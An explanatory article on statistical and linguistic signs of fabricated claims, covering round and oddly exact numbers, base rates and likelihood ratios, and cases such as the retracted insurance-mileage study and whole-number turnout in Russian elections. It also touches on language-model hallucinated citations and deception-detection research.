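# Suspicious precision and narrative fit as signs of fabricated claims

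## What makes a feature evidence of fabrication

A fabricated claim states a result, event or source with no measurement, experience or document behind it. Readers who cannot check a claim often judge it by how it looks, and two features make them particularly suspicious. Suspicious precision means that a number is rounder or more exact than the process said to have produced it would give. Narrative fit is how well a claim suits the hypothesis, story or expectation it supports. Investigators of research fraud also look for results that vary too little and for digits in odd proportions, which they can test for using Benford's law (a pattern in the first digits of many natural datasets). Psychologists have looked for comparable signs in liars' statements, and other researchers now look for them in text written by language models.

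Suppose a report states that a new ordering system cut a hospital's supply costs by exactly 50%. The figure is suspicious because supply costs are the sum of thousands of invoices, and there is no reason to expect that sum to fall by precisely half. But costs do occasionally halve, and a manager who found a fall of 48.7% might honestly have rounded it to 50%. The number alone therefore cannot show whether anyone added up the invoices. It can make fabrication more or less likely, but how much depends on facts outside the report, namely how much more often fabricators write "50%" than honest managers do, and how common fabricators are among people who make such claims.

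### Fabrication and its neighbours

A false 50% is not necessarily a fabrication. If the manager added up the wrong column, the figure still comes from real invoices and the fault is honest error. If the system ran on eight wards and the report covers only the ward where costs halved, the fault is selective reporting, which misleads through the choice of real numbers. Hartgerink and Wicherts (2016), in *Research practices and assessment of research misconduct*, describe a researcher who fails to find a predicted effect, looks at men and women separately, finds it among the women, and publishes that result as if it had been the original prediction. Falsification, which means altering real data to get a wanted result, is closer to fabrication, and surveys often count the two together.

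Selective reporting, like fabrication, produces claims that suit their story, and it is common. *Negativland*, an article on psychology's bias against null findings, cites a survey of 2,155 American psychologists in which 67% had selectively reported studies that "worked" and 54% had presented unexpected findings as expected. Admission rates for fabrication are a few per cent. Other things equal, a result that fits its hypothesis too well is therefore more likely to come from selective reporting than from fabrication.

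Rules on research misconduct also require intent. Hartgerink and Wicherts distinguish the legal question of whether a particular person meant to deceive from the scientific question of whether the data came from the source reported in the paper. The definition of fabrication above concerns the scientific question, so a manager who sincerely but falsely remembers doing the sums has still fabricated the 50%.

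A definition of fabrication that does not require intent also covers the output of language models. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) distinguishes hallucination from human falsehood because a model predicts likely next words and has neither beliefs nor an aim to mislead. A model's citation of an article that does not exist is both a hallucination and a fabrication, but some hallucinations are not fabrications. In Shao's opening example, from February 2025, Google's AI Overview repeated as fact a story about microscopic bees powering computers. The model had not fabricated the story, which came from an existing April Fool's article.

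### Why invention should leave marks

A real number comes from someone counting, weighing or asking. The instrument has a smallest division and the people measured differ from each other, so the process leaves marks on the result, including random scatter. Someone inventing a number has to reproduce those marks without running the process, which requires a correct idea of what it would have produced, and most people have a poor idea of this. Hartgerink and Wicherts point to the gambler's fallacy, which leads many people to think tails is more likely after five heads in a row. Someone who believes that will tend to invent coin flips that alternate too often.

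Hartgerink and Wicherts's main example is a table from a retracted paper by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for dozens of publications. The table holds 32 pairs of a mean and a standard deviation, and 15 of the pairs duplicate another pair. A small group answering on a short scale can produce only so many different means, and some will match by chance, so Hartgerink and Wicherts probably go too far in calling even one exact duplicate extremely rare under random sampling. Fifteen duplicates are much harder to explain by chance.

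A fabricated claim won't necessarily show any particular sign. A language model has learned from text about measurements, so its fabrications may have different flaws from a person's. A fabricator may also know which features investigators expect in real data and try to imitate them.

A cue is a feature that is more or less common in fabrications than in honest claims. The roundness of the 50% is a surface cue because a reader can see it in the claim itself. A provenance check traces the claim to what should have produced it, such as raw data, code, a cited document or a witness. For the hospital, that means asking for the invoices. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication* mentions another such check, comparing the plotted points on a published graph with notebook or computer data. Surface cues are easy to check, and often they are all a reader has. But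 even an impossible number, such as an average above the top of its scale, shows only that something went wrong, and Hartgerink and Wicherts note that honest error can produce one too.

### How much a cue is worth

Suppose that 2% of the claims in a collection are fabricated (the base rate). A cue appears in 80% of the fabricated claims (its sensitivity) and in 10% of the honest ones. Its specificity, the share of honest claims that lack the cue, is therefore 90%. The likelihood ratio is the cue's frequency in fabricated claims divided by its frequency in honest claims, which here is 80/10, or 8.

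Among 1,000 hypothetical claims, 20 are fabrications, and 16 of those show the cue. Of the 980 honest claims, 98 also show it. A reader who flags every claim with the cue will therefore flag 114 claims, and 98 of them will be false positives. Only 14% of the flagged claims are fabrications, even though the cue is eight times as common among fabrications as among honest claims.

If half of the 1,000 claims were fabrications, the same cue would pick out 400 of the 500 fabrications and 50 of the 500 honest claims, and 89% of the flags would be right. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

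odds of fabrication after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 49, which is 14% again. With the cue held fixed, the answer runs over most of the possible range:

| Base rate | Share of flagged claims that are fabrications |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |

The absence of the cue is evidence against fabrication. Its ratio is 20/90, about 0.22, which lowers a 2% suspicion to a little under 0.5%.

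Many tests give a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers usually summarise such a test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fabrication as more suspicious than a random honest claim. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The cue in the example has an AUC of 0.85 if ties count as half. Because the AUC compares one fabrication with one honest claim, it doesn't depend on the base rate, so a test with a good AUC can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags.

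Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, built a real test with nearly the same likelihood ratio to detect papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers to researchers. Their rule adds points for features such as a private email address, a hospital affiliation or a country with many paper-mill retractions, and subtracts points for others. It flagged 94% of 400 known fakes and 11.5% of 400 papers that they presumed genuine, a ratio of about 8. Among 1,000 papers from 2023, it flagged 16.3%. If p is the true share of fakes, then 0.163 = 0.94p + 0.115(1 − p), which gives p = 5.8%. At that share, only 33.5% of the flagged papers are fake.

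The 5.8% estimate is fragile. The comparison papers dated from 2000 and 2010, and a simpler rule (private email plus hospital affiliation) flagged 1% of those from 2000 and 8% of those from 2010. Honest authors' habits may have been changing, in which case the false positive rate for 2023 could be well above 11.5%. At 14%, the equation gives 2.9% fakes, and at 16.3% it gives none. Alternatively, some of the 2010 papers may have been fakes, which would raise the estimate. The choice of honest claims for comparison therefore matters a great deal. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic, and argues against running such tests automatically.

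Small differences in specificity have large effects when fabrications are rare. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model to recognise titles and abstracts that resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers. It caught 87% of the suspect papers in each of two validation sets, with a specificity of 96% in the first and 99% in the second. There were 12 false positives among 275 controls in the first set and 27 among 3,100 in the second, so the likelihood ratios were about 20 and 100. Scancar and colleagues calculate that, at an assumed base rate of 10%, around 30% of flagged papers would be false positives. Using the results from the larger validation set, the figure would be about 8%. They treat a flag as a reason for human scrutiny and do not attribute misconduct on that basis.

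Provenance checks run by software also make errors. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference-checking tools on 104 hand-verified references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones, so its likelihood ratio was only about 1.9. The best of the five reached 2.2, and one tool, HalRef, flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones. The tools misread PDF files and searched incomplete databases, and a reference missing from a database may still exist. The test was small, but it suggests that a failed automatic lookup can be weaker evidence than a good surface cue. To settle the matter, a person has to find the article or establish that it doesn't exist.

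### How common fabrication is

The best-known figure for research comes from *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009), which pooled surveys of scientists. Across seven of them, an average of 1.97% said that they had at some point invented, falsified or altered data or results (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). When asked about colleagues, 14.12% said they knew of someone who had. A later meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues (2021) estimated the rates separately, at 1.9% for fabrication and 3.3% for falsification, as reported in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025). Crone describes these as shares of journal articles, but the underlying surveys counted researchers.

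National survey estimates of fabrication by researchers differ by more than a factor of ten. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands and estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data or results within the previous three years. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) found self-reported rates of 0.2–0.3% for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

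Differences in survey method may explain some of that gap. The Dutch team used randomised response, which hides individual answers behind chance. In one version, which Fanelli describes, each respondent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or mark "yes" regardless. If 51% mark "yes", about 2% of researchers are guilty, but no single "yes" incriminates anyone, so respondents can safely be honest. However, the method magnifies errors. In the coin version, each percentage point of mistaken answers moves the estimate by two points. The response rate was also low, at 21.2% in the Dutch institutions where the team could calculate it.

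The admission rate also depends on the wording of the questions. It fell to 1.06% when Fanelli kept only the questions that used "fabrication" or "falsification". Fanelli thinks self-reports understate fraud, since scientists have strong reasons to hide it and little reason to invent it. Reports about colleagues can overstate how common it is, because several people may report the same case.

The larger problem is that these surveys measure the share of researchers who have fabricated data, while a reader needs to know the share of papers that contain it. The surveys count a researcher who fabricated once in thirty years the same as one who did so every month. Hartgerink and Wicherts found no systematic data on the share of papers with fabricated data. The closest figure they could cite came from *The Journal of Cell Biology*, where checks for image manipulation stopped about 1% of papers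 that had already passed peer review. Retractions are a poor substitute because journals retract only papers in which somebody has caught a problem. *Can I trust this paper?* also cites estimates of fraud's share of retractions that range from 20% to 94%.

Base rates also change. Badalova and Mayr report an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated citation in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and in one of every 277 in early 2026. After that rise, a cue with the same likelihood ratio would imply about ten times the odds of fabrication. The 2% in the worked example is therefore only a plausible order of magnitude for research, and there may be no figure for managers who report savings.

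### Several cues, and cues found afterwards

Suppose the hospital report shows a second cue that also has a ratio of 8. We can multiply the two ratios only if, among fabrications and among honest claims taken separately, neither cue makes the other more likely. If so, the combined ratio is 64, which raises a 2% suspicion to 57%. But a manager who rounds one figure will probably round them all, so ten round numbers in a report may be evidence of a single habit.

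The correct second factor is the second cue's likelihood ratio among claims that already show the first. Suppose the second cue appears in 90% of the fabrications with a round headline figure and in 60% of the honest claims with one. Its factor is then 1.5, the combined ratio is 12, and the suspicion rises from 14% to about 20%. Sabel and colleagues' data probably contain cues that overlap in this way. Papers with both a private email address and a hospital affiliation cluster in certain fields, such as cancer research and cardiology, and a clinician without a university email account could show both features for one innocent reason. Sabel and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how often their whole rule flags known fakes and controls, instead of multiplying ratios for separate cues.

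Choosing the cue after reading the claim causes a different error. If ten possible oddities each appear in 10% of honest claims, independently of one another, about 65% of honest claims will show at least one. Even if every fabrication also showed at least one, finding an oddity would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, whatever the ratio of the particular oddity found. A reader who names one cue in advance and then finds it can use that cue's full ratio. Hartgerink and Wicherts make the same point about the effect found only among women: the researcher has tested three hypotheses, and the result is less convincing than one predicted from the start.

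Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, warn that many statistical tests for fabricated data arose only after someone suspected the data, and that such tests may not generalise to undetected cases. An investigator who builds a test around the peculiarities of one fraud knows that it fits that fraud, but needs a separate trial to learn how often it flags honest data or the work of other fabricators.

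## Round numbers, exact numbers and rich detail

The hospital manager's 50% saving arouses suspicion because the figure is round. If the manager had reported 48.73%, another reader might have objected that nobody knows a hospital's costs that precisely and that the decimals were there for show. These two rules of thumb are opposed, and a reader who treats both round and oddly exact numbers as signs of fabrication can find fault with any figure. That reader is in effect choosing the cue after seeing the claim.

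The rule that round numbers are suspicious assumes that an honest process seldom produces them and that fabricators favor them. The rule that exact numbers are suspicious assumes that an honest process would have given only a rough figure and that fabricators add digits, either to look careful or because they let a computer pick the number. Both assumptions about fabricators are plausible, since some people type whatever comes to mind and others use a random-number generator. The assumptions about honest processes are compatible if they are applied to different kinds of numbers. A sum of invoices, a count of ballots or a reading from a digital scale is round only by chance, but a person who estimates or half-remembers a quantity usually gives a round number. Readers therefore need to know how a number was supposedly produced before they can use either rule.

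### How round honest numbers are

In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) measured how strongly people prefer round numbers when they have no reason to deceive. Forty participants read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that did not end in zero. After a two-minute break, they answered questions about 20 of those facts, with a voucher for whoever was most accurate. Of the 800 answers, 410 ended in zero, compared with about 80 expected if people had filled in the last digit at random.

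Exact answers in this experiment were slightly more accurate than round ones (the average rank correlation between exactness and accuracy was 0.22). But the seven participants who gave exact answers to every question had an average error of 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. Welsh and colleagues think these seven typed more or less arbitrary final digits when they weren't sure. Seven people are too few to draw firm conclusions from, but exactness can evidently be a habit as well as a sign of knowledge.

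Honest people also differ in how much they round. Answers to survey questions about money pile up at round numbers, and *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions* (Gideon, Hsu and Helppie-McFall, 2017) found that respondents of low ability rounded more. One set of figures can therefore be rounder than another just because different people supplied it.

Some people round a number even when they have calculated it. *Confidence Confusion*, a post about forecasting, describes combining several guesses into a probability of 31.5% and then feeling obliged to report 30%. Neither figure is fabricated, but 31.5% has false precision, meaning more digits than the knowledge behind it supports, because arithmetic produces decimals from rough guesses as readily as from measurements. The manager's 48.73% could likewise have come from an honest calculation on estimates that were little better than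 guesses.

### The mileages that nobody rounded

The best-known fabrication exposed partly by a lack of round numbers was in a study of honesty. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman published a paper arguing that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form instead of after. One of its three studies was a field experiment with 13,488 customers of an American car insurer, who wrote down the current odometer readings of up to four cars. Those who signed at the top of the form appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of 10.3%. Since high mileage can raise a premium, the higher figure suggested that they had reported more honestly.

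In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog on research methods by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, published an analysis of the data file, written with researchers who chose to stay anonymous. The insurer already held an earlier reading for each car, and many of these were multiples of 100 or 1,000, as one would expect from people reporting by hand. In the later readings, supposedly collected in the experiment, such multiples were no more common than other numbers, so a customer was as likely to report 17,498 miles as 17,500.

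Some customers would have copied the odometer exactly, but the preference for round numbers would vanish only if practically all of them did, and the earlier readings show that they had not done so before. Data Colada's explanation is that someone generated the later readings by adding a random number between 0 and 50,000 to each earlier one, which removes the rounding. A spreadsheet can do this with one short formula. The lack of round numbers would have been normal if the cars had transmitted their mileage to the insurer electronically.

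The distances driven between the two readings support this explanation. Most real drivers cover a moderate distance, while a few drive very little or a lot. In the file, the distances were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles. 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles in their first car, and none had driven further. Adding the random number would cause both the even spread and the missing round numbers, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. They do rule out different innocent explanations, since unusually careful customers could account for the exact readings but not for the sudden stop at 50,000 miles.

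Rounding also helped show that someone had tampered with the earlier readings. For the first car, half of these (6,744) were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria. Each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars had a counterpart in Cambria whose earlier readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. The Calibri readings contained the usual round numbers and the Cambria readings did not. Someone had apparently doubled the dataset by copying every record and adding a random number of up to 1,000 to disguise the copy. In a million simulations deliberately set up to favor an innocent explanation, Data Colada never got two halves as similar as these.

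Readers of the 2012 article could not have seen any of this because it reported averages. The cue became visible only after several of the original authors, with others, posted the data file in 2020 alongside a paper reporting that they could not replicate the two laboratory studies. The file does not identify the fabricator. Dan Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, so according to Data Colada the fabricator was Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company. Ariely accepted that the data were fraudulent but wrote, in a statement quoted in *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021), that the company had collected, entered and merged them before sending them to him. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, according to the UCLA Faculty Association (2023).

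### Where missing roundness is a weaker sign

The same cue had appeared in an earlier case, a study by the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters that Simonsohn (2012) examined in *Just post it*. Simonsohn already suspected Smeesters's results because the averages in them were too alike. Participants in the study stated the most they would pay for each of two T-shirts. If people picked whole-dollar prices at random, 20% would be multiples of $5. The share was typically much higher in the honest studies Simonsohn used for comparison, but it was about 20% in Smeesters's data.

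People who round one price also tend to round the next. Three comparison datasets scored between 0.57 and 0.64 for this consistency, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect consistency. Simonsohn ran the T-shirt study again with new participants and got 0.62, while Smeesters's data gave −0.04. Smeesters told a university committee that he had dropped inattentive participants, but three of the comparison items came from a study that had done the same, and the responses still included many round prices.

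Simonsohn found this cue after he had become suspicious, which would normally make it weaker evidence. The comparison studies and the new experiment largely remove this weakness because they show how often honest buyers of the same shirts use round prices.

Round numbers have been much less useful for detecting invented survey interviews. Interviewers sometimes fill in questionnaires at home instead of visiting anyone, and specialists expect their answers to contain fewer round numbers than those of real respondents. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, tested this on a survey of refugees in Germany with 98 interviewers, three of whom the survey organisation and its partners had identified as falsifiers. The falsifiers recorded slightly fewer round numbers than their honest colleagues in the interviews with individuals, but slightly more in the interviews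 about households. Out of 32 possible signs of falsification, rounding ranked 21st in the individual interviews and 17th in the household interviews by how strongly it correlated with the combined score that best separated the two groups.

With only three falsifiers, one person's habits could have produced either result. Still, there is reason to expect a weaker cue here than in the mileage file. An interviewer who makes up a refugee's working hours will probably choose a round number, much as the refugee would, while a random-number generator produces round numbers only by chance. A lack of round numbers in self-reports may therefore be more useful for detecting data generated by software than data made up by people.

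### Whole percentages in Russian elections

Polling officials calculate turnout by dividing one count by another, so there is no honest reason for the percentage to favour whole numbers. An official who invents the result, however, may begin with the percentage. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, looked for an excess of whole percentages in seven Russian federal elections between 2000 and 2012, each with roughly 95,000 polling stations. They examined each station's turnout and the vote share of the winner, which was always Vladimir Putin, Dmitry Medvedev or the party United Russia.

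They counted a percentage as whole if it lay within 0.05 points of an integer. That window covers a tenth of all possible values, so by chance about 19% of stations (1 − 0.9²) should have a whole-number turnout, a whole-number winner's share, or both. The true expectation differs a little because of small stations. For instance, a station with exactly 100 registered voters can only have a whole-number turnout.

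To allow for this, Kobak and colleagues simulated each election. They treated a station's reported turnout as the probability that each of its registered voters would vote, and drew a new number of voters at random. They did the same for the winner's share, then counted the stations with whole percentages. At a station with 1,000 voters and a 60% turnout, the simulated turnout typically lands about 1.5 points away from 60%. This removes any preference for 60.0% but keeps the effects of station size. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times to estimate how many whole percentages chance alone would produce.

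In 2000 and 2003, the real number was within the expected range. From 2004 on, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations, by around 1,000 stations in most years and by nearly 2,000 in 2008. The excess came from results above about 70%, and the largest peaks were at multiples of five such as 75%, 80% and 85%. The peaks were lopsided, with too few stations just below a whole number and too many at it or just above, as if officials had wanted to reach a target.

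Tired officials rounding the ballot counts would explain little of the excess at whole percentages, because round counts rarely give round percentages. At a station with 974 registered voters, an official who wants a turnout of 70% has to report 682 ballots, which isn't a round number. The official forms have space only for counts, not percentages. When Kobak and colleagues removed every station with a count ending in zero, the excess shrank only slightly. There was no excess at half percentages such as 72.5%, and none at whole percentages in recent elections in Spain, Germany and Poland. Within Russia, nearly all of the excess came from 15 of the 83 regions, including Moscow, and these regions also accounted for most of the other statistical oddities that researchers had attributed to fraud.

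This is strong evidence that officials manipulated results, but weak evidence about any one station. If 90,000 stations remain after the exclusions, around 17,000 would have a whole percentage by chance. Even in 2008, then, the excess made up only about one in ten of the stations with a whole percentage, though the proportion must have been far higher among stations with a figure of 85% in one of the 15 regions. A cue can therefore be conclusive for a large collection of claims even when it is nearly worthless for judging any one of them.

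The excess also does not measure how many votes officials invented. As Kobak and colleagues acknowledge, dishonest stations need not report whole percentages, and many of their ballots may be real. Neretin (2012) had already criticised Russian analysts for claiming too much on this point in *On statistical researches of parliament elections in the Russian Federation, 04.12.2011*. He accepted that statistics proved falsification in the 2011 vote, but thought they supported only a lower bound of about 1% on its extent.

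### Numbers that repeat too often

An honest measurement can't be more precise than the instrument used to make it. Data Colada applied this to a 2019 paper on experiments that encouraged workers in Chinese factories to use more hand sanitizer. The paper described a scale that was precise to 5 grams, which could show 15 or 20 grams but never 17. Yet 8.4% of the weights were not multiples of 5. The experimenters answered in a correction that they might sometimes have used scales precise to 1, 2 or 3 grams. Data Colada doubted that 3-gram scales exist. As this exchange shows, researchers can escape the cue by changing their account of how they got the numbers.

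Two of the experiments in the paper recorded weights to a hundredth of a gram. For these data, *Number-Bunching* (Simonsohn, 2019) introduced a test that checks whether values, round or not, repeat too often. Someone who makes up numbers or copies blocks of data is likely to reuse values, whereas the hundredths of a gram on a sensitive scale are effectively random.

The first step is to measure repetition. For each observation, count how many times its value appears in the dataset, and average those counts:

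average frequency = Σfᵢ² / Σfᵢ

where fᵢ is the number of times that the distinct value i appears. For the numbers 11, 15 and 15, this gives (1² + 2²)/(1 + 2), or 1.67. A dataset without repeats scores 1.

The second step is to estimate how much repetition an honest dataset of the same shape would have. Simonsohn splits every weight into whole grams and hundredths, shuffles the hundredths among the observations, and computes the average frequency again. Suppose the weights are 52.45, 52.45, 60.10 and 71.30, with an average frequency of 1.5. After a shuffle, two weights still match only if both 52s get a .45, which happens in one shuffle out of six. Otherwise the average frequency is 1. An average frequency of 1.5 is therefore unremarkable in a dataset this small.

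The last step is to repeat the shuffle many times and count how often it produces as much repetition as the real data. This happened 23 times in 10,000 for one sanitizer experiment and less than once in a million for the other. In the second experiment, the values 58.35, 58.36 and 58.38 each appeared eight times, although there were about 8,000 possible values between 20 and 100 grams.

The shuffle assumes little except that any whole number of grams can go with any hundredths. It leaves the whole-gram weights and the frequency of each ending unchanged, so it can find problems that last-digit tests miss. In the second experiment, heavier weights had slightly lower decimals, which breaks the assumption, so Simonsohn repeated the test on weights from 45 to 75 grams, where he found no such link. The excess bunching remained in that range. Rounding could not explain it either, because the most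 common values were numbers like 53.29, and the data looked even more bunched without the round ones.

Simonsohn also ran the test on data he had no reason to suspect, a set of animal carcass weights and a series of simulated datasets, and it did not flag them. These two checks are reassuring, but they do not establish a false positive rate for real research data. While looking for innocent explanations, he also found that the endings that were common in one experiment tended to be common in the other, even though the second took place three years later, in a different factory and on a different scale. The paper's first two authors asked the journal to retract it after reading a draft of his analysis.

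Number-bunching analysis in this form would give badly misleading results on the odometer readings, because honest customers bunch heavily at multiples of 1,000 and shuffling the last three digits treats those digits as random. Simonsohn warns against using it on counts, rating scales or the prices people say they would pay, because such numbers have no extra digits that are effectively random. He suggests that the measure could still be useful there if the analyst has another basis for estimating how much repetition to expect.

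### Why exact numbers persuade

Outside forensic work, readers seem to treat exactness as a reason to believe a number. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) told 112 Americans that a DVD drive sold for either $30 or $29.75 and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, participants who saw $30 guessed an average of $8.20 below that price, while those who saw $29.75 guessed an average of $4.70 below theirs.

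The effect disappeared when participants were told that a computer program had calculated the price as an average across three shops. They then guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one, a difference well within chance. Zhang and Schwarz explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker gives as much detail as is useful and no more. Listeners therefore assume that a person who says $29.75 has a reason for not saying $30. A program prints whatever its calculation produces, so listeners can't infer intent from its decimals.

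In a second experiment, participants heard that the basketball player LeBron James, ranked fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Their guesses for the eighth-ranked player averaged 41.0% after the round number and 47.3% after the exact one. The extra decimal made no reliable difference to guesses for the player ranked 108th, presumably because a fifth of a percentage point has no bearing on someone so far down the list. Zhang and Schwarz had found earlier that exactness also has no effect when listeners think the speaker is untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent.

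These experiments measured how far a number pulled people's estimates, which is related to trust but isn't the same thing. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) came closer to measuring trust in two experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the first, participants read other people's supposed answers to geography questions and thought that someone who had written 20.85 miles was more confident than someone who had written 21. In the second, participants played a price-guessing game in which some audience members suggested round figures such as $60 and others suggested figures such as $63. Players preferred to take further advice from those who had been more exact, as InvestmentNews reports in *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*.

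None of these studies asked anyone to detect a fabrication, but together they suggest that an exact figure can make one less likely to be questioned. Adding digits takes a fabricator no effort, and it helps most with readers who are not yet suspicious and are therefore the least likely to check. The Association for Psychological Science gives a similar warning about charlatans. The precision may backfire later, but only if somebody finds the error. Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that some legal research finds people more sceptical of a speaker who was confident and turned out to be wrong.

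Welsh and colleagues found that, among honest people, exact answers are somewhat more accurate than round ones, so there is some reason to prefer exact advice. But the correlation was small, and it depends on people rounding when they are unsure. It fails for anyone who always supplies every digit, including some honest people and fabricators who know that exactness impresses.

### Detail as a sign of truth

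In research on lying, honest accounts of an event tend to contain more detail than invented ones. The warning against exact numbers may therefore not extend to stories, although a detail such as the colour of the getaway car can be added for show, just as surplus decimals can.

Most cues to lying are very weak. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a meta-analysis of 24,483 people who, on average, told lies from truths only four percentage points better than guessing, or about 54% accuracy where half the statements are lies. Professionals also did poorly. Another meta-analysis, of 88 kinds of behaviour, found that liars and truth-tellers typically overlap by 96%. People rely on useless signs, such as whether the speaker looks away, and they struggle to combine even sensible ones into one verdict when many are weak and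 conflicting. Verschuere and colleagues therefore told people to judge one good cue and ignore everything else.

The first three of the nine studies used statements from students who had described what they did on campus during the previous 15 minutes. Half told the truth. The other half had just taken part in a staged exam theft and pretended they had been doing ordinary things. Some participants judged how truthful each statement was, using whatever signs they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was (in people, places, actions, objects and times) or how verifiable, meaning how much of it a camera, a payment record or an identifiable witness could confirm.

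In the second and third studies (338 participants in total), unguided judgements classified 50–52% of the statements correctly, compared with 65–67% for ratings of detail and 69–70% for ratings of verifiability. The AUC for the single cues was between 0.71 and 0.75. To get these scores, the researchers averaged many people's ratings of each statement and applied a cut-off between lie and truth that they had chosen from the other study, two advantages that an individual reader doesn't have.

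The advantage of judging detail appeared again in a fourth study with German interview transcripts. In the fifth, knowing that they were looking for lies made little difference to participants, so it did not drive them back to their old stereotypes. The seventh study showed that simplicity alone is not enough. Participants who judged video clips by how much the speaker looked away could hardly tell liars from truth-tellers, while those who judged the same clips by detail could do so easily.

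The most striking result comes from the sixth study, in which four interviewers questioned 44 students face to face. Immediately after each interview, the interviewer scored it from 0 to 10 for detail and counted any score of six or more as true. This rule was right for 91% of the truthful students and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. A score below six was nearly eight times as common among liars as among truth-tellers, about the same likelihood ratio as the cue in the worked example about fabricated claims. The estimate is shaky because only two truthful students scored below six. If four had, the ratio would be half as large.

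Studies eight and nine compared one cue with several, this time using individual readers' verdicts. In study eight, participants who judged only detail were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who judged detail and three other features. In study nine, which had 382 participants after exclusions, the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%. If readers misjudged lies and truths at the same rate, 66.4% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, far below the result from the live interviews.

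The comparison between one cue and many was not entirely fair. One of the extra cues in the eighth study, admitting a lack of memory, was no more common in true statements than in false ones, so it could only add noise. The researchers replaced it in the ninth study, but they also gave the single-cue group a cut-off of six out of ten, while the other group had to weigh four scores without a rule. Some of the gap may come from having a clear rule. The finding is still useful to a reader who has to make a decision, but it doesn't show that the extra cues are worthless. A formula that weighted them properly might do better than detail alone.

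### When detail costs nothing

Someone who really walked across a campus can easily recall incidental details, such as a cleaner with a cart, a poster by a door or a bus that never came. A liar has to invent each detail, keep it consistent with the others and remember it in case of further questions. A camera or a witness could also contradict any invented detail, so a cautious liar has a reason to stay vague. In the live interviews, the students had been told that their statements would be checked for verifiability, and they had only ten minutes to prepare.

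Rich detail can make a recollection more credible while exact numbers make it less credible, because the reader is comparing each claim with what its supposed source could have produced. Memory supplies plenty of people, places and events, but rarely a distance to the nearest metre. A witness could plausibly remember the poster, but would need a stopwatch to know that a walk took 17.4 minutes.

The detail rule should therefore fail when honest people have little detail to offer or dishonest people can easily add it. Verschuere and colleagues limit their result to statements about remembered events by people who are willing and able to be specific, and they suggest that other cues may work better for fake news. Their liars were also following instructions and risked, at most, losing some course credit. With more at stake, liars would probably work harder to add detail to their stories.

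Writing removes most of the difficulty of inventing detail. A writer can take a week, look up street names, delete contradictions and never face a follow-up question. A language model has no memory of an event to draw on, and it produces a paragraph with ten details about as easily as one with two. It can also add details to a person's lie. An honest summary of a real event may be short and vague because of a word limit. Detail could therefore be as common in fabrications as in honest claims, in which case its likelihood ratio would be 1.

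Verifiable detail is somewhat better evidence, but only if the author expects somebody to check it. A manager who lists invoice numbers to support the 50% saving risks exposure if the invoices don't exist, so a lying manager would probably prefer to leave them out. A language model runs no such risk when it fabricates a reference with volume and page numbers. Those numbers make the reference easier to look up, but they aren't evidence that the article exists until someone does so.

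## Data with too little variation

A fabricator who gets the rounding and the detail right may still make results agree too closely. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, 50 heads is the most likely count, but it comes up only about 8% of the time. Counts usually miss 50 by a few heads, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose a student hands in twenty runs of 100 tosses, all with 49, 50 or 51 heads. The chance of one such run is about 0.24, but the chance of twenty in a row is 0.2356²⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. With real tosses, about five of the twenty runs would fall in that range, and about five others would have at most 44 heads or at least 56.

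Each run looks fine by itself, and so does the average. A teacher who tested only whether the coin was fair would find nothing wrong, because ordinary significance tests detect results that are too far from a prediction. To catch the student, the teacher has to calculate how often honest tosses would come this close to the prediction.

People who invent data tend to underestimate how much real samples vary, because they expect even a small sample to resemble the population it came from. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error "belief in the law of small numbers." Simonsohn gives the example of four coin tosses. All four land on the same side 12.5% of the time, but people who imagine four tosses almost never imagine that result.

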